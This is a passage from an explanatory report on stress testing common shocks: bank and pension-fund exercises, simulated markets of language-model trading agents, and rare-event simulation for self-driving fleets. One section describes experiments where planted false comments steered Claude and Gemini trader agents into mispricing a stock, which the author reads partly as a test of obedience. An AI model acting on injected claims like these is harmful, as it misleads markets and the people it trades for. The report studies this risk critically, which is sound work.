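The Fed's scenario fixes the fall in share prices at 58% regardless of what the banks do. In a real crisis, banks and investment funds sell assets to raise cash, and their sales push prices down further. A test of one firm can treat prices as given because one firm's sales hardly move them, but doing so can cause a very large error when many firms sell together.

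Suppose a pension fund needs £1 billion in cash and plans to get it by selling bonds. Each £1 billion of bonds sold lowers the price by 1% of its starting level. A fund that tests its plan alone expects to lose about 1% on the sale, so the plan passes. If ten funds have the same plan, they have to sell about £11.3 billion of bonds to raise £10 billion, and the price falls by 11.3%. With 25 funds, the price halves. With 26, the funds can't raise the cash they need, because selling even more bonds would lower the price so much that they would raise less in total.

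Something like this happened in Britain in September 2022. Many pension funds had used borrowed money to increase their exposure to long-term gilts (British government bonds). When gilt prices fell sharply, lenders demanded more cash, and the funds sold gilts to get it, which lowered prices further. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of gilts to stop the spiral.

The following June, the Bank launched its first system-wide exploratory scenario, which looked at how firms' reactions to a crisis would affect one another. About 50 firms took part, including large banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds, other asset managers and clearing houses. The Bank gave them all the same ten-day market shock, which was faster and more persistent than recent ones. In the scenario, a sudden worsening of geopolitical tensions raised government bond yields and drove down the prices of riskier assets.

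In the first round, each firm worked out its losses and the cash it would need, then told the Bank what it would buy, sell, borrow or refuse to lend. The Bank compared these answers to find where they clashed. In the second round, it told the firms about the others' responses and asked what they would do then. For example, a fund counting on a loan could learn that banks were unwilling to lend so much, and would have to find the money elsewhere. No firm passed or failed, and the Bank did not use the results to set any firm's capital.

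The main finding was that the firms' plans were incompatible. Some funds expected to borrow more from banks against their gilts than the banks were prepared to lend during the shock. In the sterling corporate bond market, sellers would have struggled to find enough buyers, and the Bank concluded in its final report in November 2024 that this market could suddenly stop functioning. The gilt market held up better, partly because the pension funds' investment vehicles had built much larger reserves after 2022.

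The funds' plan to borrow and the banks' decision to limit lending each looked sensible on its own. A regulator could see the problem only by comparing the two sets of answers. The banks' caution made each of them safer but made the funds less safe, much as the data centers in Virginia protected their own computers by leaving the grid.

The answers were still only statements of intent. The firms had weeks to consider a ten-day crisis, and they knew the Bank would read their replies. Both may have made them sound calmer than they would be in a panic. Two rounds may also be too few, since each firm's change of plan can disrupt another's. The exercise took well over a year, so the Bank could not repeat it for dozens of shocks. Where software makes the trading decisions, testers can run the software through many rounds instead of asking its owners what it would do.

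## Tests of AI trading agents that act alike in a crisis

Researchers have built artificial markets to test whether AI traders would all sell at once, and three public institutions are now building another. Some of the results are worrying, but they depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions, and few AI agents trade real money on their own yet.

### One stock and eight pieces of false news

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, by Jillian Ross and four colleagues at MIT and Harvard, describes a market with a single stock whose true value the researchers controlled. The value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. In each round, every AI trader saw the current price, recent prices, its own cash and shares, and an imprecise estimate of the true value. It then chose whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares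 to trade. The other participants were "noise traders", simple programs whose random orders averaged zero. After each round the price changed by

δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / N,

where N is the number of traders and δ sets how strongly orders move the price. If half the traders buy five shares and half sell five, the price stays where it is. If they all sell five, it falls by 5δ, whether there are ten traders or 10,000.

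Each run used copies of one model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The researchers varied the AI traders' share of the market and measured the average distance between the price and the true value. When the information was accurate, adding AI traders always brought the price closer to the true value. In markets with no noise traders, the average distance was 1.33 for Gemini, 1.69 for Haiku and 2.10 for Sonnet. Acting alike helped here because all the traders pushed the price in the right direction.

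Ross and colleagues then gave every trader eight comments each round, all saying that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high and that traders should use a lower figure. In comparison runs, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions. With the generic comments, every order moved the price toward the true value. With the false comments, only 68% of Gemini's orders did, along with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. When AI traders made up the whole market, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of noise traders alone.

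That multiple is hard to reconcile with the rest of the design. Random orders that average zero don't push the price in any direction, so if it started at 100, a market of noise traders would be wrong by at least 10 on average, and five times that is at least 50. Yet traders who followed the false comments exactly would take the price only about 20 to 30 below the true value. Perhaps the AI traders kept selling well below the false value. Or the multiple may compare them with AI traders who read the generic comments instead of with noise traders. In that case the false news left prices roughly 7 to 15 away from the true value, which is not clearly worse than random trading.

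A bigger problem is that the false comments were instructions, so the experiment partly measures obedience. The noise traders couldn't read the comments and so couldn't be misled by them, and no human or rule-based traders received them. The result is good evidence that one false story can turn a whole population of AI traders in the wrong direction. We can learn little from it about how often real news would do so, because real news rarely comes with eight commentators who all agree and no way to check their claims.

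Ross and colleagues acknowledge that real markets have many related assets, traders who adapt and institutions that limit what traders can do, any of which could strengthen or weaken the effect. They also did not test their theory's prediction that the effect persists as the number of traders grows.

### Would a mixture of models help?

In a separate test, the researchers put seven models through 64 invented market situations, five times each. They removed the part of each model's orders that the gap between price and true value could explain, then compared the remainders between models. The remainders were more alike in pairs of more capable models, but not significantly more alike in pairs from the same company than in other pairs.

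The leftover part had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over more models could not bring it below 0.010, the part all the models shared. With N models the variance is about 0.010 + 0.011/N, which gives 0.0155 for two models and 0.0128 for four, so a mixture removes about half the variance at best. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more companies "does not address the dominant driver" of the risk. Their theory also supports this conclusion, because it shows that mixing models can cancel out the habits of each model family but not the effect of a false comment that every trader reads.

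The second reason is convincing, but the evidence for the first is weak. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies. If the seven in the test came from that list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a company, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect. The leftovers also include sensible reactions to price trends and analysts' opinions, which good traders ought to share. Above all, every simulated market contained only one family of models, so nobody observed how a mixed market reacts to false news.

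### Wealth advisers that sell on the same day

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated AI advisers that manage savings for many clients. The advisers follow fixed rules and are not language models, although Kohli based the similarity of their opinions partly on the measurements by Ross and colleagues. They trade 20 large American stocks, with real returns from 1990 to 2022.

Each adviser checks its client's risk every day. Half reduce their stock holdings when recent price swings exceed a target, and 30% halve theirs after a 15% loss. Such rules protect individual clients but can make many clients sell at once. Kohli compares the rules with portfolio insurance, a strategy in which investors used formulas to sell shares as prices fell. Investors were using it for $60–90 billion of shares when the market crashed in October 1987.

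This selling can cause more selling, as the pension funds' gilt sales did in 2022. Suppose each 1% fall in the market makes the advisers sell enough to cause a further fall of κ%. The total fall is then 1/(1 − κ) times the original one, or 1.25 times for κ = 0.2 and five times for κ = 0.8. The feedback stayed weak in most of Kohli's simulations because each additional sale moved the price less than the one before.

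Kohli's main measure is the five-day market fall caused by the advisers' own trading that is exceeded only 1% of the time. This fall was 0.62% when the advisers managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These figures are rough because another set of runs, apparently with the same settings, gave 1.95% instead of 1.41%. The falls were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with older automated advisers that reviewed clients once a month on different days.

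Kohli then tried several fixes in markets where the advisers managed 5%:

| Change | Effect on the extreme five-day fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model providers instead of one dominant provider | no measurable change |
| Strong random noise added to each adviser's opinions | 12% larger |
| Each trade spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A cap on the advisers' trading once it becomes heavy | 35% smaller |
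| Different thresholds in different clients' risk rules | 52% smaller |
| The last three changes together | 63% smaller |

Adding providers didn't help because the advisers' opinions mostly moved money from one stock to another. The whole market fell when the risk rules called for many clients to hold less in stocks. Changing the thresholds worked for the same reason that different settings would have helped the Virginia data centers, which left the grid together after counting three voltage dips. The three changes together had no measurable cost for clients, but adding strong noise to the opinions cost them the equivalent of 2.26% a year, largely because the advisers traded far more.

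The number of providers did matter when a fault began inside one model. Kohli made the advisers of a single provider too pessimistic for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served about 80% of the advisers, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the same error reached every provider, the market fell by a little over 1.2% in both cases. These results agree with Ross and colleagues' theory.

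In a replay of the 2020 crash, advisers with 10% of the market deepened a 39.7% fall by 8.6 percentage points. With the three fixes, they deepened it by about 2.5 points, though the margin of error was as large as the estimate. A replay of 2008 alone would not have revealed the danger, because in that replay the advisers slightly raised the market's lowest point by selling early and buying again before the bottom.

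However, Kohli wrote the selling rules into the simulation, so it can't show whether real AI advisers will have such rules or whether their thresholds will be as similar. The simulation also leaves out investors who might anticipate the forced selling and either buy the cheap shares or sell first and make things worse.

Two other theorists, Nagaraj and Lee, recommend almost the opposite remedy. They argue that regulators should limit shared dependence on any one model before a crisis, because monitoring cannot remove the risk afterward. They assume that the common shock comes through the shared model, while in Kohli's work it usually comes through the risk rules. Both analyses use invented or borrowed numbers for the most important quantities, so a regulator would need to find out which kind of shock is more likely before choosing a remedy.

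### The proposed "Macroprudential AI Stress Test"

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) proposes a "macroprudential" stress test of the AI models that investors use, meaning one that looks at the financial system as a whole. Regulators would simulate an error that reaches many models at once, measure how similar the models are, and count the further losses that occur as AI systems react to price changes they caused. Firms whose models behaved too much like everyone else's would have to hold more capital.

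The proposal includes an index that multiplies three estimates: the share of investors using AI (0.70), the similarity of the signals they get from it (0.60) and the strength of the feedback from prices to the values being predicted (0.28). The product is about 0.12. Meng and Chen use the same estimates, with an allowance for how strongly trades move prices, to calculate that AI makes extreme losses 18–54% larger.

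Those percentages come from a model, not from observations of a crisis. Meng and Chen inferred the first estimate from how similar American investment managers' portfolios had become, without a direct record of who was using AI. Portfolios can become more alike for other reasons, such as the growth of index funds, and Meng and Chen say their checks can't rule out all of these. The portfolio data are quarterly, so they can't show whether AI systems sold together within a day. Meng and Chen also concede that the feedback estimate doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of ordinary learning by investors, and they say their recommendations depend on the model's assumptions.

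Their simulated remedies also conflict with Kohli's. A rule that slowed trading made their market less stable, because fast AI traders withdrew and slower ones could not replace them. Kohli found that slower selling helped. The two rules differ, since the first restricts certain traders and the second spreads out each client's sales, but an official considering whether to slow AI trading could cite one simulation for doing so and the other against it. Similarly, making AI signals less alike reduces extreme losses in Meng and Chen's model, while adding providers does not reduce market-wide selling in Kohli's.

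Regulators could adopt the less controversial parts of the proposal now. They could give several firms' models the same false signal and count how many sell, which would be informative even if Meng and Chen's theory is wrong. They would need much better evidence to justify higher capital requirements, which would penalize a firm for agreeing with its competitors even when all of the firms are correct.

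### Project Logos

Project Logos is the most direct official experiment on this question. It is a collaboration between the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and two innovation centers of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). Language models will act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, deciding how to divide money among investments. Other managers will follow fixed rules under the same controlled conditions.

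The partners want to compare how the two kinds of manager interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time. They will also look for conditions that make the managers' decisions more or less alike. According to a poster for BIS's *Project Logos*, they will also study stress and uncertainty, and test ways to change the agents' behavior. They plan to produce a working prototype and a report. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and does not appear to have published any results.

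The rule-based managers provide a comparison that Ross and colleagues' experiment lacked. If both kinds of manager sell heavily after the same shock, the cause may be the shock or the limits on their portfolios, in which case replacing the language models would not help. The project could fill another gap by running the same shock through a market with one model, then a market with several.

The wording of the agents' instructions may matter as much as the choice of model. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) found, in an earlier simulated stock market, that language models stick consistently to the strategies they are given. If testers give all the agents the same instructions, some of the agents' agreement will come from those instructions. Testers could measure how much by giving the same model several realistic sets of instructions.

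### What the Bank of England plans to test

The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for stress tests specific to AI and accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected the charge in a letter that the committee published in April 2026. According to Andy Bruce of Reuters, the Bank wrote that it was already running simulations and scenario analysis, with a focus on "herding" that could make a sell-off worse. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, gave the Bank some credit but was harsher about the finance ministry, which had not committed to bringing major AI and cloud companies under its regime for critical suppliers by the end of the year.

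The disagreement was partly about timing. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had said on 1 April that firms were not yet using AI agents in ways that threatened the financial system, but that the danger could grow rapidly. A research project is a reasonable response to a danger that hasn't arrived, but the Bank's first system-wide exercise took well over a year, so the results may come too late if it waits until AI trading is common. The committee had the better argument on preparation, even if a full test in 2026 would have had few real trading agents to examine.

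By November the Bank of England had gone further, warning in its half-yearly *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. It also said that common technologies and suppliers were tying the financial system more closely together. The Bank will add threats from the most advanced AI to its 2027 operational resilience test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). That test covers how firms would cope with sophisticated cyberattacks and disrupted services. It could reveal that several banks would lose the same supplier at once, but it is not designed to measure whether their trading agents would all sell the same bonds.

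The Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario is the natural place to test whether AI trading agents act alike in a crisis, because firms in it respond to a shared shock and then to one another's plans. In October, AI-driven turmoil was among the options for the next exercise, but officials had made no decision, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The current exercise covers private markets and is due to end in 2027. Its scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies, which tests the effect on people who have invested in AI but not the behaviour of AI systems that make investments.

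Deputy governor Sarah Breeden has also suggested studying market-wide circuit breakers or "kill switches" for faulty AI traders (Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*). Testers would need to simulate these carefully, because a switch that stops every AI trader also stops the ones that are buying.

### How much AI agents decide today

AI is common in finance, but people still make most of the important decisions. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024 and found that 75% were using AI, but only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey predates the recent growth of AI agents. Breeden said in June 2026 that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly.

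Professional traders don't expect to lose their jobs to AI agents soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). They have an interest in believing this, but their view agrees with what Breeden said.

Ordinary investors may be relying on AI more than these figures suggest. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them to help with decisions about their portfolios. Most of these people presumably still place the orders themselves, but that is a weak safeguard against a shared failure if millions of them ask the same chatbot whether to sell and follow its advice. Kohli reports that one company had about 80% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. A test of autonomous agents alone would miss this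 risk, so testers should also ask popular chatbots for advice during a simulated crash and count how many customers they would tell to sell.

### Do simulated traders predict real markets?

Markets have crashed because automated traders sold together. Ross and colleagues note that trading algorithms with similar rules helped to briefly erase nearly $1 trillion of market value in the "Flash Crash" of May 2010. The simulations can't yet establish how large the effect would be with today's models, or which remedy would work best.

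Kohli's results show why it isn't enough to defend a simulated market by showing that it resembles a real one in ordinary times, though this is a common defense. The simulated index had an annual volatility of 19.5% without any AI advisers and 19.7% with advisers managing 15% of the market, compared with 18.9% in the real data. Both versions fit ordinary data about equally well but produce very different results for a crash, so evidence that could distinguish them has to come from days of stress.

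Testers can replay past crises with real language models, but the models have already read about those crises, including Covid-19. Testers could change the names and dates, though a capable model might still recognize the pattern. Crises from after the models' training cutoff are better tests, and testers should record the simulation's prediction before they see the outcome.

Trading firms could also run their agents on live prices without placing the orders. If a regulator collected those unplaced orders from 20 firms, it could see whether the agents acted more alike on bad days. For example, if 60% of the agents issued sell orders in the same ten minutes of a sudden fall, compared with about 10% in ten minutes of an ordinary day, that would be strong evidence of herding. Unplaced orders don't move prices, so the regulator would then have to feed them into a simulated market to estimate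 their effect. The simulation would only need to get the price effect right, because the agents' decisions would be real.

Meng and Chen also suggest using AI outages to measure how much AI models influence investors. On 3 September 2026, for example, Claude and Grok both began failing at about the time the American stock market opened. If many investors depended on these services, the stocks popular with their users should have traded less, or moved together less, while the services were down. One outage would be weak evidence, but the same pattern over dozens of outages would show that AI advice was already moving prices. If researchers found no such pattern, they would have reason to doubt simulations in which AI already has a large influence.

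Regulators can use simulated crashes to find faults in trading agents before these results are available. The Federal Reserve's stress tests also use hypothetical recessions that are not forecasts. If a firm's agent starts selling whenever eight strangers say that a stock is overpriced, the firm should fix it, even if nobody knows how far the market would have fallen.

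## Generating rare scenarios for one self-driving car and for a whole fleet

Developers of self-driving cars, like builders of artificial markets, rely on simulation because the failures that worry them are rare. They have good methods for finding and counting the failures of a single car. Testers can use much of the same mathematics to estimate how often a common shock would stop a whole fleet, but they then also have to simulate the services the cars share.

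The simplest method is to simulate ordinary driving many times and count the failures. If a car fails in one run in a million, 100 million runs produce about 100 failures. That count varies by roughly its square root, or 10, so the estimate is typically off by about 10%. In general, measuring a small failure probability f with a typical relative error of ε takes about

1 / (fε²)

runs, as O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, point out. If each run covers one minute of driving, 100 million runs add up to 190 years of driving.

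### Making rare cases common

Importance sampling reduces this cost by simulating rare cases more often than they occur, then weighting the results to recover the true rate. The estimate of the failure probability is

(1/n) × the sum over all n runs of I(x) × p(x)/q(x).

Here x is everything that varies from run to run, such as the positions and movements of nearby road users. I(x) is 1 if the car fails in that run and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of x is p(x) in real driving and q(x) in the tester's simulation. If the simulation produces a situation 5,000 times as often as real driving does, p(x)/q(x) is 1/5,000, so each failure in that situation counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

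Suppose a pedestrian steps out suddenly in one real run in 10,000, the car hits 1% of those pedestrians, and it never crashes otherwise. Its true failure rate is then one in a million. If a tester makes a pedestrian step out in half of all simulated runs, each of those runs gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, a pedestrian steps out about 10,000 times and the car crashes about 100 times. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million. Plain simulation would need about 100 million runs to be as precise.

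Now suppose the car has a second weakness. In one real run in 100,000, a truck ahead drops its load, and the car crashes in 20% of those runs. That adds two failures per million, so the true rate is three in a million. If the tester's simulation never includes a falling load, the tester will still estimate one in a million, with the same small margin of error, and can't tell from the results that two-thirds of the risk is missing.

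For the estimate to be right on average, q(x) must be above zero wherever a failure can happen in real driving. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) states this condition, but meeting it isn't enough. A cautious tester might draw a tenth of the runs from ordinary driving, so that every real situation has some chance of appearing. Falling loads would then appear in one run in a million, with a weight of 10. In 20,000 runs, the chance of seeing no crash with a falling load is still 99.6%. In the remaining 0.4% of cases, a single such crash would make the estimate more than 150 times too high. The estimate would still be right on average, but almost every individual test would miss the second weakness.

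### Hostile traffic on simulated highways

O'Kelly and colleagues put one self-driving car among five simulated human drivers on a 2 km stretch of the I-80 highway in California. They trained the simulated drivers on video of real traffic from the same stretch. They chose q with the cross-entropy method, running a batch of simulations, shifting q toward the most dangerous runs and repeating the process. In the resulting traffic, other vehicles boxed the car in, and those behind it drove about 20% faster.

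This traffic produced dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as plain simulation. For a driving system that used cameras, finding q took 20,000 runs, on top of the 50,000 for the estimate itself. The results also depended on how O'Kelly and colleagues defined danger. They measured the time to a collision from the center of the car, which made sideswipes seem more dangerous than front or rear collisions, so the search produced many sideswipes.

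Feng and colleagues achieved a much larger speed-up. In their simulation, the surrounding cars drive normally most of the time, but a neural network controls when one of them makes a dangerous move. Most moments in traffic involve no danger and are useless for training the network, so the researchers removed about 99.8% of the time steps from its training data.

On a simulated two-lane highway, plain simulation needed 190 million tests of 400 meters each to measure the crash rate to within 30%. The new method needed about 91,000, or about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the new method's hostile traffic, but the number of tests fell by less than that because the crashes had very different weights. By the published rates, the new method needed about 290 crashes to match the precision that plain simulation reached with 30.

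The researchers then drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million for plain testing. These speed-ups can't be compared directly with O'Kelly's because the roads, driving systems and crash rates differed. One likely reason for the gap is that a run's weight is a product over every altered moment, so altering only a few moments keeps the weights from varying widely.

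For shared failures, the bigger limitation is that Feng and colleagues' simulation mainly varies the road geometry and the moving objects. These are two of the six layers in a model of driving scenarios that they mention. The other four are road furniture and rules, temporary changes, environmental conditions and digital information. Shocks that hit many cars at once mostly affect those four layers. A blackout changes traffic signals, a storm changes the weather, and a network failure changes the digital information that reaches the car.

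### Searching for the likeliest failure

Importance sampling works well only if the tester has some idea of where the failures are. Adaptive stress testing looks for them by letting a learning algorithm control everything random in the simulation, such as wind, sensor errors or other people's movements. The algorithm searches for the most probable sequence of these disturbances that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid midair collisions.

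The algorithm learns from a score with three parts. Each step adds the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance the algorithm chose, so a less likely disturbance lowers the score more. A run that ends in a failure adds a bonus. A run that ends safely subtracts a penalty that grows with how far the run was from a failure, which helps the algorithm learn from near misses.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian if three independent things happen, each with a probability of 0.1. The probability of all three is 0.001, and their logarithms add up to about −6.9. Suppose the car also hits a pedestrian who sprints at a speed only one person in 100,000 would reach. The logarithm of that probability is about −11.5. The first crash scores higher, so engineers learn about the more probable problem first.

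*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to one car approaching a crosswalk. The algorithm controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements. The car was deliberately simple and ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. The search exploited this weakness to cause collisions. The researchers used the Mahalanobis distance to measure how unlikely each disturbance was, as Breuer and colleagues did in their search for a bank's worst plausible scenario.

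*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in practice, adaptive stress testing tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided and to rediscover the same kinds of failure. The researchers found a wider range of failures by building knowledge of driving into the score. Even then, the most likely failure may account for little of the total risk. A car might have one path to a crash with a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 others with a probability of one in 100 million each. Together, the others are 100 times as likely as the first. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues) therefore treats finding the most likely failure and estimating the overall probability of failure as separate tasks.

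Lee and colleagues also developed a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for scenarios in which one fails and the other doesn't. They suggest using it to check whether a software update has introduced new problems. A tester worried about shared failure could instead reward only scenarios in which both systems fail. If the two systems belonged to rival robotaxi companies, the search would look for the most likely event that makes both fail.

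More recent methods need less tailoring. *RiskFlow* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for relying on variables chosen in advance or on separately trained models. It steers an existing traffic generator toward dangerous scenarios without retraining it. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) looks for danger in how a scene starts rather than in how other drivers behave, which could help avoid generating crashes that depend on implausibly aggressive drivers.

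### Generated tornadoes and floods

The newest simulators are world models, which generate the video a car's cameras would record. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), the driving system chooses how to steer and brake, a conventional simulator updates the positions of the vehicles, and the world model draws the next camera images. The driving system then reacts to those images. A small steering error therefore changes the next images, which can lead to a bigger error. *ZYT-World* (2026) points out that testing the car on a fixed recording misses such effects.

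Waymo (2026) announced its own World Model in February, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with lasers. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a raging fire and an elephant. Engineers can describe a scene in words, change the car's route or edit the layout, including the state of the traffic signals. They could presumably simulate a street where the signals are dark.

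*Point as Skeleton* (2026) notes that older simulators that reconstruct a recorded drive are most reliable near the path the car originally took. A world model can generate what the car would have seen on a different path, but the result may be wrong.

Researchers check realism in several ways. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports two standard scores, FID for images and FVD for video, which compare statistical features of generated and real footage. NVIDIA also ran the same driving system in a simulator based on reconstructed scenes, to see whether it behaved similarly. Both checks are most useful where real footage is plentiful. A good average score on ordinary streets is little evidence that a generated scene of a flooded street at night is realistic, because few real recordings exist to compare with it.

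*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) reviews 200 papers on world models and concludes that these models are not yet true simulators. They reproduce visual patterns from their training data but do not solve the equations of physics. Objects can appear or vanish without cause, and the same action can have different effects at different times. If a car fails in a generated flood, it may have handled the water badly, or it may have reacted reasonably to an image of something physically impossible. Of the 163 papers that built a model, only six built one that lets other software look up the state of objects or physical quantities during the simulation. Without that information, a tester may have to judge the water's depth from the video.

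Generated scenes also do not come with the real-world probabilities, p(x), that importance sampling needs. A tester can use a simulated tornado to find a weakness but not to calculate how often that weakness will matter. Waymo's announcement gives no realism scores, no estimates of how often its rare events occur, and no figures for how often its cars failed in them, so outsiders can't judge how much safer the simulator has made the fleet.

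Some failures are also too common to be explained as rare events. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026, after some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then updated its software to reduce the problem, but three more cars entered closed lanes within days. Earlier in the year, Waymo had recalled thousands of cars because some had entered freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

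These incidents happened one by one because the cars came to closed lanes at different times, even though the whole fleet needed the same fix. If an earthquake closed several freeways within an hour, the same weakness could affect dozens of cars at once.

### Why testing one car many times isn't enough

O'Kelly's simulation contained six vehicles, but only one was under test. Feng's and Koren's experiments also tested one car, and Waymo's published examples show one car at a time. Researchers have built generative simulators for city-scale traffic, such as SceneDiffuser++ (2025), but a fleet test also needs to model the company's remote staff, depots and mobile connections.

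Running a one-car test 1,000 times doesn't show how a fleet of 1,000 cars would behave, because each run assumes that a remote agent is free. If each car has a 2% chance of getting stuck in a power cut under that assumption, about 20 cars get stuck, and the number hardly ever exceeds 35. But if all 1,000 cars share one overloaded team of remote agents, 500 might get stuck.

### A test with two levels

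A fleet test needs two levels of chance, one for the shock that all the cars experience and one for the details that differ between them. It could work as follows:

1. Draw a common shock at random, including its size, location, starting time and duration.
2. Place every car in it, each with its own position, battery charge, passengers and surrounding traffic.
3. Run the shared services once for all the cars. There should be one queue for remote help, one mobile network, one group of tow trucks and one street map, so that a stopped car can block the cars behind it.
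4. Record the share of the fleet that fails, for example by blocking a lane for more than ten minutes.
5. Repeat with a new shock and new details for each car.

Generating realistic video for every car would take a great deal of computation. A four-hour power cut with 1,000 cars, repeated 1,000 times, would require 4 million car-hours of simulation. To use less computation, the tester can simulate a few hundred individual cars in detail, measure how often they ask for help and how long they wait before pulling over, and put the results into a simpler fleet model that tracks only positions, requests and delays. This shortcut could miss how stuck cars change the situation for others, so the tester should also simulate a small part of the fleet in full detail.

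The fleet model needs its own realism check, and a past incident can provide one. Waymo could enter the conditions of the 20 December 2025 blackout into the model, including the staff on duty, and see whether it predicts a surge in requests at about 5 pm and roughly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. Because engineers could adjust the model until it matched that blackout, they should also test it, without further adjustment, against smaller outages and the events of 4 July 2026.

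### An example with three shocks

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars in one city and wants to know how often a shock will stop more than a fifth of them. For each kind of shock, the yearly rate of such failures is

(shocks per year) × (chance that one of them stops more than a fifth of the fleet).

The table uses invented numbers.

| Shock | Times per year | Chance of stopping over a fifth of the fleet | Large failures per year |
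|---|---|---|---|
| City power cut | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Loss of the mobile network | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Flood | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.32 |

The company should expect 0.32 large failures a year, or about one every three years. If they occur independently, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 27%.

The total also shows where an improvement would help most. A power cut is the most dangerous shock when it happens, but losing the mobile network causes more large failures because it happens more often. If engineers halved the fleet's chance of a large failure when the network goes down, the total would fall to 0.245. Making the fleet immune to floods would reduce it only to 0.27.

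A company in many cities faces such events more often. By August 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). If each city had the rates in the table, there would be almost five large failures a year across the 15. If one remote team served every city, a surge of requests from one could also delay help in the others.

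### Where the numbers come from

The more events a tester simulates, the more precisely they can estimate the chance that a shock stops the fleet. With 1,000 simulated events of each kind, random error in the total would typically be about 0.01.

Simulation can't estimate how often the shocks happen, because the tester decides how many to simulate. As in the earlier blackout calculation, those rates have to come from outside records. O'Kelly and colleagues similarly write that an estimated crash probability is meaningful only if the tester can estimate how often each traffic condition really occurs.

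Those records are often short. If the figure of 0.2 power cuts a year comes from four cuts in 20 years, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.5 a year, at 95% confidence. That uncertainty alone puts the total between about 0.23 and 0.51 large failures a year, or roughly one every two to four years, and more computing power would not narrow this range.

The recorded rate of a shock and the simulated results must cover the same events. If the records count every power cut that affects at least 10,000 homes, but the tester simulates only cuts that affect 100,000, multiplying the two numbers overstates the risk. Testers can still concentrate on large power cuts if they weight the results by how common each size is. The whole procedure is a form of importance sampling, because the tester simulates 1,000 power cuts for a city that has one every five years, then corrects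 for the real rate.

It can therefore miss whole kinds of shock, as a poor choice of q can. The table has no row for earthquakes, so they add nothing to the total, however badly the fleet would handle one. Adaptive stress testing could help find missing combinations within one kind of shock. A learning algorithm could vary when the power fails, which neighborhoods lose it and how many remote staff are absent, and search for the most likely power cut that stops a fifth of the fleet. It could not find earthquakes unless someone had put them into the simulator.

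The company also has to re-estimate the chances of a large failure as its fleet grows. Waymo's fleet grew by about half between February and November 2026.

### When two shocks arrive together

The total of 0.32 comes from counting the three shocks as separate events, but one storm can cause a flood, a power cut and a network failure on the same day. Mobile networks need electricity, so a power cut can also cause a network failure. If power cuts and network losses were independent and each lasted half a day, the table's rates would make them overlap about once in 3,650 years, and the company could ignore the possibility.

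Adding the rows would then count some bad days more than once and miss any extra harm from the combination. The tester should give the combination its own row and simulate it separately.

Suppose that half of the city's power cuts also bring down the mobile network, and that when both fail, more than a fifth of the fleet stops in 95% of cases. The other numbers stay the same.

| Shock | Times per year | Chance of stopping over a fifth of the fleet | Large failures per year |
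|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut only | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
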